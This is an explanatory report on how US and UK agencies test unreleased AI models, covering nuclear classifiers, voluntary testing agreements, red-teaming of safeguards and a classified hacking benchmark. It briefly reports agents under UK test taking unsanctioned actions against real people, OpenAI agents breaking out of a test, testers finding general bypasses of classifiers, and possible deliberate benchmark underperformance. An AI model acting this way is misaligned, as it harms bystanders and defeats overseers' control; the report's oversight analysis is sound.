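Anthropic says the classifier "still performed well" but has not published detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic. Staff could estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily by reviewing the flagged conversations. To estimate how many concerning conversations the classifier missed, they would have to search through millions that it didn't flag.

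### Whether chatbots matter for nuclear proliferation

Sceptics doubt that any of this makes much difference, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is usually getting the material rather than the knowledge. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide, years of work and, in practice, a government's resources. A group without the material cannot build a bomb even if it understands the physics, and a government that can build the plants can also employ physicists.

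To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose a group has a one in 10,000 chance of obtaining the material and a 30% chance of managing everything else. If a model raised the 30% to 90%, the group's overall chance of success would triple, but only from 3 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000. In biology, materials are often easier to obtain, so more depends on knowledge and skill.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier serves no purpose.

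Khlaaf is probably right that Claude has not read classified weapons documents. But a model might still combine scattered public facts into something the government considers secret, as the government accused *The Progressive* of doing in 1979. The NNSA was in a good position to test whether Claude can do this well enough to matter, but any answer it reached is secret. A classifier can also help identify users who keep trying to get help with a weapon, and they deserve attention even if the model's answers are worthless.

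The materials argument is harder to answer. Critics can say that it applies best to small groups, and that a government that has nuclear material, or is close to having it, might use a model to save time on engineering. They can also point to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and need neither enriched uranium nor plutonium. These weapons are far easier to make than a nuclear bomb, though far less deadly. The NNSA tests for both nuclear and radiological risks.

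Yet the point about governments is a weak defence of Anthropic's classifier, because a government could avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The classifier is most likely to catch people with few resources, who are the least able to obtain the material for a bomb. The sceptics are therefore more convincing about lone users and nuclear explosives. The case for testing is stronger than the case for the classifier, because officials need to know what models can do whether or not one company can block the answers.

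Anthropic's publications now give nuclear risk less prominence. The contents list of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four priority risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models and automated research. The contents list of the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes chemical, biological and cyber tests but no nuclear section. The change suggests that Anthropic now worries more about biology, but it doesn't show that nuclear testing has ended, because the company says it also considers risks outside the February report important.

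### Other developers and the national laboratories

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, hoping the partnership would become an industry blueprint for other developers to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. More than a year after the offer, no other developer appears to have announced that it has done so, though one could have adopted it quietly.

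OpenAI has used outside experts instead. It recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to probe a version of its o1 model without safety refusals. A senior member of its national security team found them, and the company screened them for relevant experience in government and industry. Using outside experts is quicker to arrange than a Top Secret system, and the company can keep the transcripts. But specialists who know official secrets aren't allowed to use them to grade answers in an ordinary company test, so the method can't fully replace the NNSA's.

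According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, the NNSA leads testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government. The page refers to models in general, so the work may well extend beyond Claude.

Most of the other public work with the Energy Department's national laboratories is about using AI or testing it for different dangers. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of biological risks, and it later ran the small laboratory pilot with o1. By August 2025, as NNSA (2025) reported, OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from all the NNSA laboratories share. The models are there for national security research, but already having them on a classified network should make them easier to test there. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership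 with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI describes a role for its researchers with security clearances and says it expects the work to lead to joint safety projects on nuclear and other weapons.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the company's work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose researchers used Claude to imitate cyber attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant.

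CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that these partnerships spread sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security than others, and raise the stakes of intellectual property theft by hackers. The higher stakes might deter some adversaries, but they also make escalation more likely if an attack happens.

### After the government's break with Anthropic

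On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The company had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. By then, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees, according to *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

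Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether their nuclear testing continued after that review. Anthropic did continue some classified work with the government. In June, an official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested a Mythos model on highly secure government computer systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). That exercise was a search for security flaws and did not test nuclear knowledge.

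Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA because it already has the indicators. But it would find it much harder to tell when the indicators were out of date, or whether a newer Claude model could give help that the 2024 models could not.

A bill in Congress would make testing AI models for nuclear risks less dependent on relations between one company and one administration. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) describes the ATOMIC Act, sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. The bill would have Energy Department laboratories test advanced models for these risks before their public release. It would cover developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or had trained models with very large amounts of computing power. It would count a model's production of Restricted Data as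 an "AI nuclear incident". A developer without access to the government's classification guides could not reliably recognise such an incident.

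## How governments get and test unreleased models

The NNSA could test Claude only because Anthropic cooperated, and nearly all government testing of unreleased models depends on the developer's cooperation. American and British testers work under voluntary agreements in which a company gives officials early access to a model and the officials tell the company what they find.

### What a testing agreement covers

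The American agreements are memorandums of understanding. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that these are not legally binding, so a company that holds back a model breaks a promise but not the law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 with CAISSI, which was then the US AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to provide its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI.)

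According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, CAISI gets privileged access to a company's models and a waiver of its terms of service. In return, CAISI shares its results confidentially so that the company can improve its safeguards. Testers need the waiver because their work involves doing things the terms forbid. A member of the public who repeatedly tried to extract weapons advice would risk losing their account.

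Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on September 12, 2025, describes giving both governments a range of versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on a weakly protected version before trying it on a stronger one. Anthropic also told them how its safeguards worked and what weaknesses it already knew about, gave them its detailed rules on forbidden requests, and let them see its classifiers' scores as they worked.

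OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, including prototypes of safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected defences, including account bans, so that testers could examine one layer at a time. It points out that real attackers lack these advantages and would have a much harder time finding some of the same failures. That is fair, but attackers can keep trying for years, while testers often have weeks, and inside information is an easy way to make up some of the difference.

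Feedback is most useful while the developer can still act on it. From May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, its staff met with UK AISI about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical periods.

As publicly described, these agreements don't let the government block a release, and the company decides what to fix. The government can use the results for its own purposes, and one of CAISI's stated goals is to pass findings to national security agencies for their own missions. The NSA, for example, might want a report on a model's hacking ability to help it protect American networks or spy on foreign ones.

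The government also has powers outside the agreements, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models. Companies know this when they decide whether to show CAISI a new model, so their participation is probably less voluntary than it appears from the memorandums.

### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's testers first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business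 day.

This was a real improvement, but two facts weaken it as evidence for testing before release. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the released version, so the product was apparently already public when the testers found the flaws. The flaws also put the product's users at risk and had nothing to do with whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

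UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general way around all of them took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, which would probably have led OpenAI to ban a real attacker.

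Government testers also found a general way past Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying type of weakness instead of blocking only that method. This kind of fix is more valuable because attackers can often get past a narrow patch by slightly varying their method.

NIST confirms that both companies made security improvements as a result of CAISI's joint work with UK AISI. But these accounts all come from participants, who benefit from a story of successful cooperation. Neither company describes a flaw that it decided not to fix, so readers can't tell how often the companies follow the testers' advice when a fix would be expensive or delay a release.

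### The new agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Those partnerships are presumably the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treats the renegotiated deal as one with the three new companies.

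The administration did not disclose the terms, so outsiders have to infer what changed from how officials describe the purpose. In 2024 they emphasised research on safety risks and ways to reduce them. In 2026 they emphasised national security, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of international competition in AI. The Action Plan also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, some of which it can download without permission. The testing seems to have changed less than how officials describe its purpose. Developers still provide models before release, "frequently" with safeguards reduced or removed, which implies that some models are tested with their safeguards intact.

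CAISI, a small office, had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests done after release, and NIST gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how many models the government examined while their developers could still easily change them.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording makes this optional. Classified testing would have the same advantages and drawbacks for these companies as the NNSA's tests of Claude had for Anthropic.

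Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The software industry welcomed them. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISSI was the right place for this work and that evaluation should be federal. OpenAI also wants the federal government to lead, arguing that no state can fully match federal expertise and resources. Companies have a commercial reason to agree, since one national system would be easier to deal with than separate rules in many states.

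The government can now get unreleased models through a separate voluntary programme under Executive Order 14409, as well as through CAISSI. The NSA has a key role in the programme. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

### Borrowing experts through the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISSI gets much of its specialist knowledge from other agencies, through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It set up the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

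- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were helping to develop tests, joining red-teaming exercises and commenting on CAISI's evaluations.

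The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. CAISI's own national security evaluations cover fewer subjects. Its slides list cyber, chemical and biological abilities, and the NNSA leads nuclear and radiological testing.

The main advantage for a developer is that one agreement can bring in specialists from all these agencies. The company doesn't have to negotiate with each agency, and it can keep closer track of who has its unreleased model. CAISI gets expertise it could not afford to hire, but it depends on people whose own agencies set their priorities and can call them back to other work.

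CAISSI gets access to private tests through separate agreements with outside organisations, including METR, RAND, Scale AI and SecureBio. One of these partnerships produced the DualChem chemistry benchmark, which FedScoop covered in October 2026. The government's results are somewhat less independent when its tests come from the same organisations that developers use. Developers already run many of SecureBio's biology tests, for example. If CAISSI ran the same questions, it could catch mistakes in how a company conducted a test, but it would probably miss any dangers the questions don't cover.

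### How the British institute compares

UK AISI also began with "Safety" in its name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the word to "Security" in February 2025 to reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the British staff and testing figures below come from DSIT's annual report (2026). The budget comparison comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

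| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | DSIT |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements with five named developers | Voluntary agreements with "the major frontier developers" |
| Work completed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models tested |
| Technical staff | Small team, plus experts from other agencies | More than 100 |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much, or roughly $80 million |

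The two totals for completed work are not comparable, because a single model may go through several evaluations. The budgets are a more useful comparison, but they exaggerate the gap between the two countries because CAISI can call on experts from the NSA and the national laboratories, whom other agencies presumably pay. Even so, a large permanent team can more easily do long projects, such as the hardest of UK AISI's cyber ranges, which took five months to build.

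The American and British institutes have often worked together. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work closely with its British partner in giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two ran the 2025 safeguard tests together. This collaboration gives Britain access to American companies and the United States the work of Britain's much better-funded team.

### The British institute misses a model

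Developers can withhold voluntary access to unreleased models. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving UK AISI access, although it did give access to comparable American organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

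Anthropic did not publicly explain why it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing, and none of the obvious explanations is fully convincing. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, which fits that explanation. But UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

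Another possible explanation is the July incident, in which agents under test at UK AISI acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards, and UK AISI paused its own riskiest ones. These pauses would have been a sensible reason for delay, but at about the same time UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Another possible explanation is that the AI Security Institute lost access because its public report on the incident attributed nearly all the unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the company acknowledged failures in its model's behaviour. But under any voluntary system, a developer could withhold access in response to criticism. The institute tests safeguards both to inform governments about risks and to help developers improve their systems. To inform governments,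 it sometimes has to embarrass the companies whose goodwill it needs for its work with developers.

UK AISI could still find problems in Mythos 5.1 after launch, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards beforehand. Commentators disagreed about whether this was a one-off or a trend. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, called it "just the start of what is to come". UK AISI was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so OpenAI has not followed so far.

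Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute without legal powers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law would make it harder for a company to skip a test without explanation. But its effect would depend on how much developers want British customers, because a company could release a model at home first and bring it to Britain later. The same requirement would be much harder to avoid in the United States, where most of these companies are based.

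### CAISSI's changes of director

CAISI has had more trouble with its leadership than with access to models. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but he was out of the job within days. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Two months earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a less specific account from a Commerce official, who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

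His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July. The department gave no reason, and Quartz (2026) reported that the department planned to announce a successor within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running CAISI.

If the Post's account of Burns is right, the episode points to a lasting recruitment problem. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them. An administration can reasonably worry that a former employee will favour an old employer, but if it excludes everyone with that background, it will have few experienced candidates. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules could address much of this worry, for example by keeping a director out of decisions about a former employer.

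In the autumn, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. There is no sign that the new name changed the centre's testing work.

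### Moving closer to the White House

On October 12, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

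Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluation reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone changed a conclusion.

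Supporters of the move expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This argument has some merit. A warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it reaches the people who can act on it only after the release, and a small office two levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to overlook.

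CAISI was never very independent, because it has always answered to a political appointee, and the White House reportedly had a say in choosing its director before these changes. UK AISI is not formally independent either. DSIT's annual report names two functionally independent parts of the department, and the institute isn't one of them. In practice, its findings are protected mostly because it publishes many of them.

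The promised benefits of moving closer had not arrived by November, which weakens the case for it. The centre still had the same $10 million and no permanent director, and moving three senior people out of a small office could leave it with less capacity to run tests. More money and a publicly stated right to report findings without White House approval would address much of the criticism while letting the centre keep its influence.

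In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

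## The classified US benchmark for hacking ability

Unlike UK AISI's cyber ranges, the US government's new test of hacking ability has secret tasks and a secret pass mark. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told agencies to create a classified benchmark and use it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government early access to those models. The government has refused to publish the rules for taking part, although the order did not make them secret.

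### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order contains the testing provisions (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days, until August 1, to carry them out. The Commerce Department, whose testing centre signed the voluntary agreements with developers, has only a consulting role.

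Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, this means setting the threshold, and the clause doesn't specify who decides whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the NSA director to have both jobs, which is the natural reading because the order names nobody else. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

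Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These organisations, which the developer and the government choose together, get the model before the public does, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long this early access lasts, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

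Under clause 3(c), Section 3 does not authorise the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it leaves the government's other powers unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

An earlier draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web, a technology news site, but Trump called off a planned signing on May 21 because he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that even participation in the voluntary version could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The June export controls make that more plausible.

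The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that gave a novice substantial help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not qualify as covered under clause 3(a). The order has no equivalent process for chemical or biological ability. The Commerce Department centre's voluntary agreements cover those subjects, but they have no government threshold that triggers a review.

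*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's policy analysts at the Congressional Research Service, lists several other problems. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. And if the government gathers sensitive details of many companies' models in its own systems, those systems become a more attractive target for spies.

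### A finished framework that the public can't read

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official wouldn't describe its contents. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and the threshold is also classified, but the official didn't claim that the framework was. Just because things are unclassified, the official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

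Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. On August 4, a larger group of companies went to the White House to review the text. Forlini (2026) described it as the "current draft", so it may have been less finished than the official suggested. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. One of her sources said that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

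Outsiders know about the framework's contents from people like this source. The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, but the source said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risks". Those risks could include biology, but the only benchmark the order provides is for hacking, so it isn't clear how officials would test for anything else.

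Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Results for earlier versions can quickly go out of date, as UK AISI's results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did within weeks. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a month before launch has little time to retrain the model. A launch-ready model also normally has its safeguards on, and the reports don't mention whether testers get a version without them. If testers don't, a model could score low because it refused the tasks, even if it was able to do them.

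During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's own employees would have limited access. Nolan points out that many earlier proposals overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. Limiting employees' access would partly address this, but it would also make the 30 days a greater burden on developers, who use their newest models in their own work.

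It is also unclear whether a developer may show a covered model to a foreign government (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The answer matters to UK AISI, which did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. A general ban looks unlikely, since the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, but outsiders can't rule out restrictions on particular models.

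### What smaller developers objected to

The day after the meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models. The companies that make them avoid a month's delay and can use the time to catch up, but some worry that customers will treat a closed model that has been through the review as "government-approved" and avoid anything that hasn't. Some don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did.

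*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the text. The large companies that commented on the draft could argue for terms that suited them, and they now know what the rules require. A smaller rival with a closed model that might qualify has to plan without knowing the requirements. It could ask the government, but only about a model it has already started to build.

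The exemption creates a larger problem for security because an attacker can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model after release. Nolan notes that the exemption also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American programme would have had little chance of getting those early. The government can test them after release without anyone's permission. The omission matters more for future American open models, whose developers might have agreed to a review.

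### The lawsuit and the 60 withheld pages

On August 7, the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for what the group calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture": the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for deciding who gets access. It does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, so even a complete victory would not let anyone check whether the benchmark works.

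The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Its letter came with an index describing each record without revealing it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the contents:

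| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security, cybersecurity information-sharing law, confidential business information |

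The first row is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, because the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Perhaps parts of the seven pages describe the classified benchmark, but the government also claims that it can't separate out and release even one passage. Someone may also have classified the document later. The ordinary classification rules allow this even after a FOIA request, if a senior official takes part in the decision.

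The claim that internal deliberations are protected also looks weak for this document. That protection normally covers advice given before a decision, and the administration describes the framework as finished and has shown it to companies. But the same exemption also covers presidential communications, so the government may have a better argument than the index shows.

Judges often, but not always, defer to agencies on national security. In an unrelated case summarised by the Justice Department (2025), a court found that the intelligence director's office had offered "little more than boilerplate language" for withholding two paragraphs. No court had ruled on the AI records when Bot Mutiny described them in November.

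Protect Democracy also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework (second row). The government identified only the draft order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A voluntary programme may not need much legal authority, but the question of authority becomes much more important if the review works like a licence in practice.

### Whether the NSA has designated any model

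Neither the government nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model.

The withheld messages are the best clue that officials have applied the label. According to the index, they identify trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", so officials treated at least one model as covered. But the first message dates from June 25, more than five weeks before the deadline for the benchmark and framework. The government was then letting selected organisations use Claude Mythos 5 while the export controls were still in force. Protect Democracy also alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. The early messages may concern one of these arrangements, with officials using "covered" loosely and without a formal finding by the NSA director.

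The last message dates from September 17, well after the deadline, so a model may well have been formally designated by then. An outsider can't tell which model it would have been, what it scored or how far it exceeded the threshold. It isn't certain that the benchmark was ready on time, because the White House's August statement covered only the framework.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

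A published benchmark can become unreliable because developers can train on its questions. With an ordinary benchmark, the worry is that companies will do this to raise their scores, but here they may want lower scores, since a high score can delay a release. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. If the tasks were on the internet, a developer could also train on them by accident, and the model might then reproduce memorized solutions and cross the threshold without being especially dangerous.

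The benchmark could also help adversaries. Realistic tasks might reveal techniques the NSA itself uses, or unfixed flaws in real software. Even a list of subjects would show which kinds of attack worry the agency most. These are strong reasons to keep the tasks and solutions secret, and they also apply to a good private benchmark. Scale AI keeps the DualChem questions private for the first of these reasons.

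The case for keeping the threshold secret is less obvious. A foreign government that knew the pass mark would learn something about American priorities, but it couldn't reproduce the test without the tasks. A better argument for secrecy is that a developer might keep a model's measured score just below a published threshold. That would be good if the score were lower because the model had become less dangerous, but bad if the company had only found a way to lower the score without reducing the danger.

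Developers have to plan around this. Axios reports that companies want to know early whether a model in development is likely to be covered. If a company releases a major model every three months, an unexpected 30-day review takes up a third of the cycle, and the trusted partners' period adds more time. A company can ask about each model, but it can't learn from the answer how close its next model is to being covered.

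Misclassifying models is the more serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark has 50 independent tasks, that a model tries each one once, and that it is covered if it solves at least 30. A model with a true success rate of 55% should fall short, but by luck it would solve at least 30 tasks more than a quarter of the time. Nearly one time in five, a model with a true rate of 65% would miss the threshold even though it should qualify. The NSA surely employs people who can do this calculation and repeat the tests, but nobody outside can find out whether they did.

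Set-up errors are harder to anticipate than luck. UK AISI's hardest range had one that gave agents extra access, and outsiders can judge how much it matters only because the institute disclosed it. The same mistake in a classified range could lead officials to designate a model that shouldn't qualify. A fault that blocked a legitimate route through the network could lead them to miss a model that should, and that model would reach the public without the extra scrutiny.

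Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators can't know whether the government's review checks for the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Evaluators may therefore duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has filled. The group also warns of favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, argues more directly that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before and hasn't earned blind trust. Secret criteria make it very hard for a company to show that the government has treated it unfairly, though they don't prove that any company has been.

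On balance, the government has a convincing case for keeping the tasks secret, an arguable one for the threshold and a poor one for the procedure. It could publish how many tasks the benchmark has, how often it repeats them, whether safeguards are off and how it handles borderline scores. None of this would tell an attacker how to break into anything, and UK AISI already publishes similar details.

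### Senator Warner's account of the NSA's tests

On June 11, a result from classified testing reached the public without those details. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

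The NSA had not confirmed that an AI had breached its systems, but by the weekend of June 20, people on social media were sharing the line as if it had. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner accurately but said the line had lost crucial context as it spread. In a longer version of the quotation on the blog Virtual Uncle, Warner argues that the country can't rely on voluntary testing alone, because the next company's chief executive might be less ethical than Anthropic's.

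On June 23, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an authorised exercise with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The two accounts differ greatly. In XBOW's earlier tests, Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which makes the official's version easier to believe. But Warner was repeating what he said the head of the NSA had told him, and an anonymous official has reasons to play down weaknesses in government networks. Both may also have been right about different parts of the exercise, or Rudd's words may have changed slightly in the retelling.

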